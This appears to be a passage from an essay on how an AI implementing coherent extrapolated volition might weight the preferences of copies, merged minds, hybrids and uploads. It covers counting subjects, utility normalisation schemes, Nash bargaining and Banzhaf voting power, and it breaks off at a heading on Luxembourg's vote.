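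Consent gives the rule some support, because both copies remember agreeing to the arrangement, whereas children never agree to the terms of their birth. But someone may have duplicated a person without permission, and even if the person did agree, a promise made before the copies existed separately is a weak reason to limit their say for centuries.

Giving each copy a full vote after a long enough time apart is the obvious repair, but it would let a person who made a thousand copies go from one vote to a thousand by waiting, say, a century. The rule would also have to specify whether that time is measured by the calendar or by the copy's own experience. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with human-like abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would live through a century in just over five weeks.

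Another repair sets the copies' combined weight by how much their wishes differ instead of by time. If the wishes of two copies have correlation ρ, the formula for shared errors given earlier counts the pair as 2/(1 + ρ) independent beings. Their combined weight would be 1 if they agreed completely, 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5, and 2 if their wishes were unrelated. This fits the example well, but the same formula would reduce the voting weight of biological twins who think alike. Applying it only to copies would make the weights depend on history again.

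### Children born after the shares go out

Counting original people also requires a decision about people who do not exist yet. If the AI issues shares once, to everyone alive at the start, children born later have a weight of 0 unless they inherit all or part of a share.

Letting children inherit their parents' shares keeps the total constant but soon makes people unequal. Suppose each member of a couple starts with one share, and the couple divides both shares equally among its children. An only child inherits 2 shares, and a child with three siblings inherits 0.5. If two only children marry and have one child, that grandchild inherits 4. If two people with three siblings each marry and have four children, each grandchild inherits 0.25, one sixteenth as much.

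Giving every newborn a fresh share avoids this and is the more natural reading of Dearnaley's rule, since a baby is a new biological individual. But it lets parents, unlike copiers, add to the total weight. This difference is easiest to defend on practical grounds. Having a child takes nine months and raising one takes many years, so few people would do it to gain a vote. Shulman and Bostrom's reactor would remove that safeguard. At one baby every five minutes, it would produce more than 100,000 a year, and its owner's family could outvote a town once the children were old enough.

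The rule of one share per original person thus depends on originals being slow to make. If they could be made quickly, the AI would have to limit the number of births, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, or limit the shares given to new originals.

### A single will with two votes

Extending this rule to merged minds has its own difficulty, because a merger can change which outcome wins. Suppose Albert and Carol want outcome x, Bob wants y, and all three feel equally strongly. Outcome x wins by 2 to 1. Albert and Bob then merge into Albob, who thinks it over with both sets of memories and wants y. Albob has two shares, so y now wins by 2 to 1.

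If Bob had persuaded Albert to support y without merging, y would also have won by two to one, and both men would have kept their votes. So Albob's two shares don't seem unfair just because they let one mind outvote another. If Albob had only one share, the vote would be tied, and merging would have halved the two men's combined influence.

A married couple can later disagree and split their votes, however, in a way that a single mind cannot. Before the merger, Carol could win a majority vote by persuading either Albert or Bob. If Albob has two shares and Carol is the only other voter, her vote can never change the result. Albob also has only one life to live under the AI's decisions, while the couple have two. Two shares are therefore too many if votes exist to protect the people who have to live with the outcome, but correct if votes exist to keep a bargain among the original people.

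Inherited shares also do not determine how many volitions the AI should extrapolate. Halfway through the merger, the total weight is 2, but it could belong to two minds with one share each or to one mind with two. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, Tomasik (2015) observes that individuation matters for utility functions too, because a utility function comes from the preferences of a unified system. The AI could extrapolate the pair both as two minds and as one, and act where the results agree, but where they disagree it still has to decide how many minds there are.

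### Why the number of subjects may not be whole

If subjects can be counted, giving each subject a vote would give one to Albob and one to each of Farah's copies. Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together. A man who tastes a cake dipped in tea, feels the warmth of the tea and remembers his childhood has all three experiences in a single field of consciousness. A simultaneous experience that is not unified with those three belongs to another subject. They choose this narrow definition because it is the hardest case for their view, since people accept more readily that bodies or unconscious processes might overlap than that streams of experience might.

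Their argument starts from theories of what makes a mental process conscious. Suppose the brain systems that receive a global workspace's broadcasts form two clusters, with some information reaching both and some reaching only one. There might be one subject with patchy internal communication, or two subjects that exchange messages. Higher-order theories hold that an experience is conscious if another mental state represents it in the right way, and one brain could contain two monitoring systems that track partly the same experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, meaning influence over other processes in the brain, and a process could influence some of these processes but not others.

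Integrated information theory is an exception, because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that the lines it draws to do this are implausibly sharp, so a tiny structural difference could change the number of subjects by any amount.

They then borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Luke Roelofs. Start with two separate conscious brains and join them one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject. There are four possibilities:

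- The number of subjects is the same throughout, and is not zero.
- There are no subjects at any stage.
- The number changes suddenly at some particular connection.
- The number changes gradually.

The view that the number of subjects never changes requires a radical form of panpsychism, in which every collection of conscious things is itself conscious. The view that there are no subjects implies that no one is conscious. If the number changed suddenly, one neural connection would make the difference between two subjects and one. Anyone who insists that changes are always sudden must also believe that no way of joining any two brains could produce an in-between stage. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find that too bold to accept without a strong argument, so they conclude that the change can be gradual.

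The usual objection is that nobody can imagine being one and a half subjects. One reply is that the demand to imagine this contradicts itself, because it asks for a single, unified idea of what it is like to have experiences that are not fully unified. This reply removes the objection but doesn't prove that in-between cases exist, so a person can still choose to accept a sharp line rather than a fractional subject.

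### From subjects to votes

Even if Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, a system halfway between one subject and two need not get a weight of 1.5. They describe an AI consisting of an orbiting computer and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. It might be one subject if the connections are dense and 201 if they are sparse. They doubt that a system in the middle should count as 101, because that makes it sound too much like 101 ordinary people. A network or a shape in several dimensions might describe it better, but a voting weight has to be a single number.

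The number of votes overlapping minds get depends on how subjects are counted. If two alien brains have a million experiences each and share only the faint sound of a distant motor, they are plausibly two subjects. If they instead share a million experiences and differ only in that one has a green dot at the edge of its vision and the other has a red dot, they are plausibly one subject with a slight division. Counting every distinct field of experience, however much the fields overlap, would restore whole numbers, but it would give the second system two votes because of two coloured dots. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also think this result is wrong.

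The Hogan twins are a real case that points the other way. They are conjoined twins with overlapping brains who can report each other's sensory experiences but have different personalities. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use them to ask whether every such pair must contain exactly one subject or exactly two. Few people would want to wait for the answer before giving the twins two votes. Their different personalities seem reason enough, which suggests that votes do not quite belong to subjects in this narrow sense. Inherited shares also require a judgment here, because the twins' brains did not start out separate and there was no earlier time when they could be counted as two unconnected individuals.

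### A test for split brains, implants and uploads

Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, compare two methods for counting the subjects in a body. They assume that there is always a definite number, which Schwitzgebel and Nelson deny.

The *duplication strategy* comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's work on split-brain patients. These patients can say what appears on the right side of their vision and draw what appears on the left, but not the reverse. Some other patients have remained conscious after surgeons removed a whole hemisphere. A split-brain patient without the left hemisphere, or without the right, would be internally the same as one of those patients, so each half-brained system must be enough for consciousness. A split-brain patient therefore has two sources of experience, but may still be one subject, because the sources might work together.

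The next step is to check whether the patient can use information from both hemispheres together in speech, reasoning and deliberate action. If not, and if experiences belong to one subject only when such combined use is possible, there are two subjects. Philosophers dispute whether combined use is necessary. Some hold that a split-brain patient has unified experience but cannot report it as a whole.

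For case C, the method gives a fairly clear answer of two sources of experience and one subject. Each brain was conscious on its own before the merger, so there are two sources. But the two parts of a fully merged mind share whatever either can consciously recall, and this information is available for joint use, which makes them one subject. For case D, the method cannot show that an upload is conscious, because software is not an internal duplicate of any brain. But if one copy is conscious, an identical copy on identical hardware must be too. The two copies are separate subjects because they cannot use each other's information without sending messages.

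The implant in case B is more like an octopus's arm. About 350 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm can still coordinate sensation and movement, so some researchers have suggested that an octopus contains nine subjects. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that an arm isn't a duplicate of anything known to be conscious. The alternative is a *mind-first strategy*, which means identifying separate minds by how independently they work and then determining whether each is conscious. This requires theories of both mind and consciousness. They also warn against inferring how many minds an intact animal has from what its parts can do once severed. Similarly, an implant would not be a second subject just because it could plan a holiday on its own, so case B still counts as one subject.

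### Whether a second copy adds experience

Case D assumes that two identical copies have two streams of experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls this view Duplication and defends it against Unification, the view that identical brains share a single experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain. Current evidence makes it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure, which Bostrom finds far less plausible than Duplication.

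He then asks when the second experience begins, using the example of a computer that runs a conscious mind and has each of its wires divided lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing. Sliding a thin insulating sheet along that line creates the second mind, because each half could then respond differently if its inputs differed. Moving the halves apart afterwards makes no further difference.

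An engineer could also add the insulation one component at a time, so that larger and larger fragments of the experience come to exist twice. Bostrom finds a stranger kind of gradation in computers with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output only with a certain probability, but on one run every gate happens to give the right output. A perfectly reliable computer that went through the same steps would run a mind, and one whose parts behaved completely at random would not. Bostrom sees no plausible cutoff between these extremes, so he concludes that a run on a computer of intermediate reliability might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. A pair of partly separated computers could similarly produce a fractional number of minds between one and two.

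A mind at 0.85 would have less experience in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache. The experience would not feel dim or faint. Bostrom allows that such cases might instead be indeterminate, and that the fraction would then make our ordinary concept of a mind more precise.

This gives the idea of a fractional subject a definite meaning, but it would be an odd basis for voting weights. An upload's weight could rise when a technician replaced a worn chip and double when someone slid insulation into its wiring. It would think and want the same things throughout, and it couldn't tell that anything had changed.

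Wei Dai raises a different doubt in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. In his thought experiment, everyone lives in a simulation that runs as 100 identical, unconnected copies. Its owners are short of money and can either shut down 99 copies or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Each option saves one copy on average, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain and expects most people would agree, because extra identical copies seem to add little.

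One commenter replies that the choice would look more evenly balanced if another 50 copies were guaranteed to survive elsewhere. That fits Dai's intuition, since the survival of at least one copy seems to be what matters. Dai offers no theory to explain the intuition, and it conflicts with Bostrom's point about pain. People may care about survival differently from how they care about suffering. The intuition supports having identical copies share one vote, but that support weakens as the copies become less alike.

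### Minds within minds

Counting subjects is even harder if one subject can contain others. Tomasik considers a thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to carry out the operations of a brain. If the whole system is conscious, it is an additional mind, and the citizens remain conscious while taking part. One could count the citizens and then add the collective mind, but the system would work almost as well without one unimportant citizen, and it is unclear whether that smaller system was already a separate mind.

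Each obvious remedy has a drawback. Counting only the smallest minds or only the largest leaves out the collective or the citizens, respectively. Counting every possible subsystem gives an enormous number. Ten people contain 1,023 groups of one or more, and Tomasik notes that the observable universe, with about 10⁸⁰ atoms, contains about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ subsystems. It seems more promising to Tomasik to look for the smallest system that fits a template for each kind of experience, but there might be astronomically many templates. For now, he uses what he calls a hacky approach, picking out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level.

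That may be good enough for estimating suffering, where a rough total can still guide action. It is worse for votes, because someone has to decide which levels are obvious, and that decision could change who wins. Nesting is easy to handle with inherited shares. If ten people form a collective mind, they can keep their ten shares or give some to the collective, and the total is still ten.

### Votes by share and welfare by subject

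A system could count votes per original person and suffering per copy. Dearnaley instead uses one number for everything, so the copies of an upload divide one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth among themselves. If a thousand copies of Farah were in agony, their suffering would then count no more than one person's. Bostrom's argument for Duplication makes that hard to accept, and the case against manufacturing voters doesn't require it.

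A more defensible arrangement would count each copy's welfare in full and divide only the vote. Shulman and Bostrom's version of the rule allows this, since it applies only to voting power. But CEV protects beings through the wishes of those in the base. If the AI simply maximises Σ wᵢuᵢ(x), halving a copy's weight also halves the effect of its wish not to suffer. Protecting each copy's welfare in full would require either that other people cared about it or that the AI had a rule against causing suffering that did not depend on votes.

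### The weights in the four cases

The table assumes that the implant in case B has no share of its own, that case C is fully merged and that uploads are conscious.

| Case | Inherited shares | Conscious subjects now |
|---|---|---|
| A: unmodified human | 1 | 1 |
| B: hybrid | 1 | 1 |
| C: merged being | 2 | 1 |
| D: each copy of the upload | 0.5 | 1 |
| D: both copies together | 1 | 2 |

Neither approach reduces the hybrid's voting weight. The only fraction in the table comes from dividing a human vote between copies, and it does not mean that either copy is half human.

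If the person in case D had survived the scan, the inherited share would be divided among three beings. If the upload took half before copying itself, the survivor would keep the other half and each copy would get a quarter. Counting subjects would instead give the three of them three votes. If the brains in case C were linked more weakly, the inherited total would still be 2, but the number of subjects might lie somewhere between one and two, and there is no agreed way to turn that into a weight.

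## Whether a weight means anything without a common scale of preference

The methods described so far each produce a weight, such as 0.6 for a hybrid's share of biological operations or 0.5 for one of two copies. A weighted sum multiplies that weight by the strength of a preference, which has to be measured in some unit. The earlier examples assumed a common scale. An AI that extrapolated real volitions would have to find one, and the usual way of deriving utilities from choices doesn't supply it.

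### Utilities have no natural unit

The standard method of assigning utilities, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between gambles. It assigns a person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome gets 0.7. As long as her choices are consistent, the resulting numbers predict how she would choose between any two gambles. The endpoints are only a convention, and a scale from 0 to 1,000 would predict exactly the same choices.

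These numbers do allow comparisons of one person's preferences. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that if moving from A to A′ matters more to someone than moving from B to B′, they will prefer an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. But no choice of this kind links two people's scales. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the utilities alone could not make it true that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

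Suppose a human with a weight of 1 gains 10 units of utility from outcome X, and a hybrid with a weight of 0.5 gains 15 from outcome Y. Neither gains anything from the other's outcome, so X wins by 10 to 7.5. Doubling all the hybrid's utilities changes none of its choices, but it raises the hybrid's gain from Y to 30, and Y then wins by 15 to 10.

The AI could restore the first result by halving the hybrid's weight to 0.25, because

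wᵢuᵢ = (wᵢ/2)(2uᵢ).

Only the product of the weight and the unit affects the result, so a rule that hybrids count for half has no definite meaning until someone fixes the unit. The zero point does not affect the ranking, because adding 100 to all the hybrid's utilities would add 50 to the total for every outcome.

An implant could also alter the utilities by changing only its user's attitude to risk. If the person in the first example became bolder, she might accept a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome instead of the middling one, and the middling outcome's utility would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to Harsanyi that such numbers need not measure how well a person's life is going. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the word "well-being" probably never had a precise enough numerical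 meaning for Harsanyi to get it wrong. This reply defends Harsanyi's way of measuring one person's utilities, but it doesn't provide a unit shared by two people.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. Greaves notes that if the planner satisfies the theorem's conditions, the planner's ranking can be written as an unweighted sum by choosing a suitable unit of utility for each person. With any other choice of units, the weights have to correct for the change in scale.

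The theorem also allows the weights to depend on what people want. According to *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017), a planner could almost ignore someone for having "bad taste", or give extra weight to someone with unusual wishes in order to protect a minority. The theorem would also allow a planner to give hybrids full weight when they shared the humans' preferences and hardly any when they didn't.

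*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that if the AI and everyone it serves choose consistently between gambles, any method other than adding utilities on a common scale can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everybody. That is a good reason to look for a common scale, and economists and philosophers have proposed several.

### Giving everyone the same range

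The simplest proposal sets every being's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Adding up utilities on this scale is called *relative utilitarianism*. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of conditions weaker than those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The rule drops Arrow's requirement that society's choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two, because strength of preference shows only when people compare both options with others.

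*CEV-inspired models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this scale to CEV. It sets a person's 1 at the expected utility they would get if the AI did exactly what they wanted, and their 0 at the expected utility they would get if the AI worked completely against them.

Fractional weights have a clear meaning on this scale. Börgers and Choo derive relative utilitarianism from three conditions and the requirement that the planner respect unanimous preferences. *Separability* means that the planner's trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. *Invariance* means that this trade-off doesn't change when people revise their views of options that they all regard as equivalent to gambles among the others. Given enough variety in the possible preferences, these two conditions give each person a constant weight, and only the third condition, *anonymity*, makes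 the weights equal.

A designer could therefore drop anonymity and give hybrids a weight of 0.5. Shifting two percentage points of probability from a hybrid's worst outcome to its best would then count as much as shifting one point for an unmodified human.

But enhancement can move the ends of the scale. Suppose Grace's utilities run from 0 to 10, and she values a new park in her town at 5. The park's value is half her range, so it counts as 0.5. She then gets an implant that leaves these preferences alone but lets her appreciate a new kind of art, which she would value at 1,000. The park now counts as 0.005. She would still make the same choices about the town, but her say in its affairs has fallen to a hundredth of what it was, a much larger reduction than halving her voting weight would have caused.

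An implant that removed the capacity for agony would have the opposite effect. It would narrow the person's range, so every remaining preference would count for more.

A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* gives a simpler example. Alice and Bob both like cookies, but Bob also hates whippings. Bob's preferences span a wider range, so Alice gets more cookies, even though nobody is ever whipped. Someone replies that the AI could first discard any outcome that it could improve for one person without making another worse off. This would remove the whippings but not Grace's art, because Grace wants it.

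Another commenter points out that people who expected this treatment would have a reason to flatten the extremes of their own utility functions. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no way of rescaling and adding utilities is immune to lying unless one party dictates the result. Lying might not be a problem if an AI could read people's wishes directly, but a hybrid might be able to change what it really wants.

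### Giving everyone the same variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject equal range. They mainly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, which is formally the same problem. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she must tell the truth.

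The theory that forbids lying has so much influence because it places nearly every option at one end of its scale or the other. A being who regarded every outcome as either perfect or intolerable would have similar influence. On most questions, that being would easily outweigh one with moderate views about ordinary outcomes and extreme views about a few.

They instead propose giving every utility function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. They offer two arguments that this gives everyone an equal say.

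The first begins with a being that is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no influence. Every being may then move its utilities the same total distance away from indifference. If that distance is measured as an ordinary straight line, all beings end up with equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other scales. Counting only the largest deviation leads back to equal range, and adding up all the deviations equalises the average distance from the median.

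The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is how often a voter decides the result. It requires that a tiny increase in weight bring every voter the same expected gain, and only equal variance achieves this. If one considers only the chance of being decisive and ignores the size of the gain, one gets a different scale, which equalises the average difference between pairs of options. The three philosophers favour equal variance partly because it is the only scale that both arguments support.

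To see how enhancement affects these scales, suppose an unmodified human values half of all outcomes at 0 and half at 10. A hybrid assigns the same values, except that it values a small share of the better half at 1,000. The table compares their unweighted influence on a choice between an outcome they both value at 0 and one they both value at 10.

| Share of outcomes the hybrid values at 1,000 | Hybrid's say under equal range | Under equal variance | Under equal average distance from the median |
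|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% of the human's | 5% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 45% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Equal variance is much better for the hybrid than equal range if the exceptional outcomes are rare. But how rare they are depends on how the AI counts outcomes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight each option by the probability that the decision-maker gave it before learning anything about the world, and they assume a single set of probabilities when comparing people. Two designers with different starting probabilities could therefore differ by a factor of nine on how much say the hybrid gets, as in the first two rows. It is also unclear whether an outcome counts as rare if a superintelligent AI could bring it about at will.

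*Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes a scale that avoids counting outcomes. It compares each being's best outcome with what that being could expect if the AI picked someone at random and did whatever they wanted. This doesn't help Grace. If she and one neighbour are the only people, and the neighbour's favourite outcome is her worst, the implant raises the gap between her best outcome and her expectation from 5 to 500, so the park again counts for a hundredth of what it did before.

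Rescaling utilities separately for each decision would help her, since the art isn't an option when the town is deciding about a park. But when there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has one at 0 and the other at 1. The sum becomes a weighted majority vote and strength of preference is lost, so cutting the power to a hybrid's implant would count no more for the hybrid than delaying a telescope.

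Such votes can also produce cycles. Suppose one being ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if one being has a weight of 0.5. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method of rescaling decision by decision can produce such cycles, and they prefer a single scale for all decisions.

### The thermostat objection

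All these scales rely only on the structure of each being's preferences. Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to giving agents an "equal say" in this way:

- It ignores psychological complexity, so a digital thermostat may get the same weight as a complex mind.
- It ignores emotion and the other signs people use to judge how badly they or others want something.
- It gives powerful agents with good alternatives the same weight as agents with neither, so the powerful may have no reason to cooperate.

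In the first case, a thermostat set to 20 degrees would have a best and a worst outcome, as a person would. If it "wanted" only its own room at that temperature, satisfying it would take little. If it "wanted" the whole planet at 20 degrees, its preference would compete with everyone else's.

This objection gives graded weights a purpose. If the scale makes all beings equal, w is the only way left to show that one mind is richer than another. A designer could exclude the thermostat or give it a weight of one in a billion. But that number would have to come from something like Kagan's levels of status or a measure of intelligence, which have their own difficulties. It would also determine most of what a comparison of preference strengths was supposed to determine.

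A fixed weight helps less with the second objection. A hybrid that felt everything twice as strongly but made the same choices would have the same utilities on any of these scales. Doubling its weight would correct for this. But if the implant intensified only its feelings about music, the right correction would vary between questions, and the AI would have to compare the feelings themselves.

### Comparing minds through shared human psychology

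People make such comparisons all the time. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who can't use a concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He argues that these judgments have a factual basis because human minds follow common psychological laws. Let Aᵢ be person i's circumstances and Rᵢ a list of the personal characteristics that shape what they enjoy, including their genes, education and experience. Their utility is then

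Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where V is the same function for everyone. Differences between people are all in R, and V puts them on one scale.

Nobody knows V precisely, and Harsanyi expects mistakes, particularly about people from very different cultures. He doesn't think these mistakes make the comparisons meaningless, but he is less confident about some cultural tastes. If a group claims to love an obscure form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

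A superintelligent AI would presumably know V far better than any economist, and for unmodified humans it might need none of the artificial scales. It is less clear whether the same V applies to a hybrid. An implant that speeds up arithmetic would just be another entry in R. But if part of a hybrid's motivation runs on machinery with a different design, the laws that link human circumstances to human satisfaction may not apply to it. In that case, the AI couldn't tell how much the hybrid wants something even from perfect knowledge of human psychology. Grace's art is a stronger case than Harsanyi's because no human brain can appreciate it.

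Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends another common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Enhancement causes trouble for this unit too. Suppose an unmodified human can distinguish 50 steps between boredom and delight, and an implant that sharpens self-awareness lets its user distinguish 100. If each step counts equally, the user's delight counts twice as much, even if it is no more intense.

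Another approach is to ask which life an impartial person would rather have, the human's with X or the hybrid's with Y. Harsanyi assumed that people would all choose the same way if they didn't know which of the two they would be. *Fair Utilitarianism* reports that other writers have strongly disputed this. The assumption looks especially doubtful if only some of the judges have implants, since those with and without them might disagree about what it would be like to live as the other group does.

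The four cases are easier than this suggests. An upload that works exactly like the original brain should follow the same psychological laws, so comparing it with a human is about as hard as comparing two humans. The person in case B remembers life before the implant and could judge whether wanting something feels stronger now. Albob could draw on the memories of both Albert and Bob. If enhancement came in small steps, the AI might connect a very unusual mind to an ordinary one by comparing each stage with the one before. Each comparison would add some error, because people judge their earlier feelings with their present minds. The AI could not use this method for a mind that never had a human stage.

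Comparison therefore gets weaker as minds diverge. This is a problem for any rule that bases weights on similarity to humans, because comparison works best for beings that would get a weight near 1 anyway and worst for those that would get the deepest discounts. In the example of X and Y, the result flips if the hybrid's preferences are more than a third stronger than the AI estimates. Raising the hybrid's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would matter less, since Y would still lose by 10 to 9. For a very alien mind, the AI's estimate might be off by more than a third, so arguing over the first decimal place of its weight would be pointless.

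### Bargaining without a common scale

If the AI can't compare strengths of preference, it could look for terms that everyone would accept. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours approaches based on agreement over adding up preferences, partly because a single number may misrepresent values that people can't rank against one another. It also proposes replacing the idea of one powerful AI serving humanity's combined preferences with many AI systems, each following norms that people had agreed on for its role.

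A designer who wanted to keep a single AI could return to the weighted Nash bargaining solution. If dᵢ is being i's utility without an agreement, the AI chooses, among outcomes that leave nobody below that level, the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ.

Doubling the hybrid's utilities also doubles its d, and so doubles its gain from every agreement. If its weight is 0.5, this multiplies the product for every outcome by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the order of the outcomes stays the same. Changing the zero point has no effect on the gains, because the change cancels out when d is subtracted.

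Suppose a human with a weight of 1 and a hybrid with a weight of 0.5 divide a resource. Each values its share in proportion to the share's size and gets nothing without a deal. If the human's share is s, the AI maximises s × (1 − s)^0.5. This is greatest when 1/s = 0.5/(1 − s), so the human gets two thirds and the hybrid one third, whatever units the AI uses to measure each one's utility.

The weight has a clear meaning here too. Giving one party twice the weight of another has the same effect as letting it send two negotiators with identical wishes. In the choice between X and Y, if neither party gets anything without agreement and the AI can use a lottery, the solution is a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Y. Doubling the hybrid's utilities, which reversed the result of the weighted sum, does not change this solution.

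*Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes Nash bargaining as a *collective* way of scaling utilities, because each being's scale depends on everyone's preferences. If the AI can use lotteries, the chosen outcome also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each being's unit is the amount it gains from the agreement. The bargain therefore settles the scale and the outcome together. A single bargain over the AI's whole plan also avoids choices that are worse for everyone than an available alternative, because switching to that alternative would raise the product that the bargain maximises.

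One objection is that the bargain can ignore differences in how much people care. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide some tokens that Bob values far more than Alice does, yet the Nash solution gives them equal numbers. The post argues that the mistake is to bargain over the tokens alone. If Bob could take all the tokens and compensate Alice with money, both would be better off. Similarly, a hybrid that cared deeply about its implant could make concessions on other matters in return for a guaranteed power supply. An AI that bargained over everything at once could arrange many such trades.

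### What each side gets without a deal

The drawback of this method is that outcomes depend on each party's fallback. When two parties divide a resource as above, each gets its fallback plus a share of the remainder proportional to its weight. If the hybrid could secure a quarter of the resource by itself, three quarters would remain to be divided. The human would get two thirds of that, and the hybrid would get one third and keep its quarter. Both would end up with half, so the hybrid's modest fallback would cancel the discount.

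Grace's art can help or hurt her in bargaining, depending on her fallback. Suppose she has a weight of 0.5 and her neighbour has a weight of 1. They bargain over whether the AI will create the art, which the neighbour doesn't care about, and how to divide some everyday goods, which each values at 10 in total. If Grace would get the art even without a deal, she also gets a third of the everyday goods. If she needs the neighbour's agreement, she gets the art but none of the everyday goods. Raising her weight to 1 wouldn't change that, because her gain from the art is already so large that adding some everyday goods would barely increase the product.

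Shulman and Bostrom accept that bargaining would answer their objection about powerful agents, but they warn that it comes close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable, however little bargaining power the vulnerable have. Commenters on *CEV-inspired models* disagree about whether this bias toward the powerful is always unfair. One suggests that rich people may have earned their advantage by saving. Others reply that they may have inherited their money, won it in a lottery or stolen it, and that bargaining power doesn't distinguish between these. A hybrid's fallback could likewise result from its own work or from its implant manufacturer's control of the power grid.

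A designer could replace people's real fallbacks with invented ones. Setting everyone's fallback at nothing would ignore existing power, and the resource in the simple example would then be divided by weight alone. Using a lottery over dictators as the fallback would allow the threats Cederborg described. Giving each of the two parties half the resource as a fallback would leave nothing to bargain over, so they would get equal shares whatever their weights were.

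## Whether graded weights give graded influence

Fractional weights looked attractive because a person might pass from case A towards case D without noticing a boundary, and it seems wrong for their weight to drop from 1 to 0 at an arbitrary point on the way. This argument assumes that a small difference in weight makes a small difference in influence. That depends on the aggregation rule, and it is most clearly false in a majority vote.

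### Majority votes among three or four beings

In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that voter can change the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain the measure by imagining that every voter tosses a fair coin and votes yes on heads. A voter's *voting power* is the probability that the other votes fall so that this voter's vote decides the result. The *Banzhaf index* divides each voter's power by the total for all voters, so that the shares add up to 1. It is named after the American jurist John Banzhaf, who reinvented Penrose's idea in 1965.

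Suppose two unmodified humans, each with a weight of 1, and a hybrid with a weight of h between 0 and 1 vote on a motion. It passes if its supporters hold more than half of the total weight. Any two voters can pass it, even the hybrid and one human, because their combined weight of 1 + h is more than the other human's weight of 1. Each voter therefore decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time. All three have a voting power of 1/2 and a Banzhaf index of 1/3, whether h is 0.01 or 0.99.

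If a third human is added, any two humans have a combined weight of 2, while the remaining human and the hybrid have 1 + h, which is less than 2. Two humans who agree therefore always win. In a yes-or-no vote, at least two of the three humans always agree, so the hybrid's power is 0 and each human's index is 1/3. The table extends both cases to hybrid weights of 0, 1 and slightly more than 1.

| Hybrid's weight | Hybrid's Banzhaf index with two humans | With three humans |
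|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1.01 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the hybrid wins with the support of any one human but loses if all three oppose it. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) describes a company with the same structure. Its four shareholders own 42%, 40%, 9% and 9%. The largest shareholder has half the power, and the second largest has no more than either of the two smallest.

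These results do not depend on Banzhaf's way of counting. *Approximating power by weights* (Kurz 2018) gives another example, in which three shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17% of a company and many small investors own the rest. Any two of the three can outvote everyone else, so the three have equal power and the small investors have none. Any index that treats interchangeable voters alike and assigns no power to a voter who never affects the outcome will give the same result. The defect would remain even if the AI knew exactly how human everyone was, so it is separate from the errors that majority voting makes when the humanity of a whole class of beings is in doubt.

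### Luxembourg's vote

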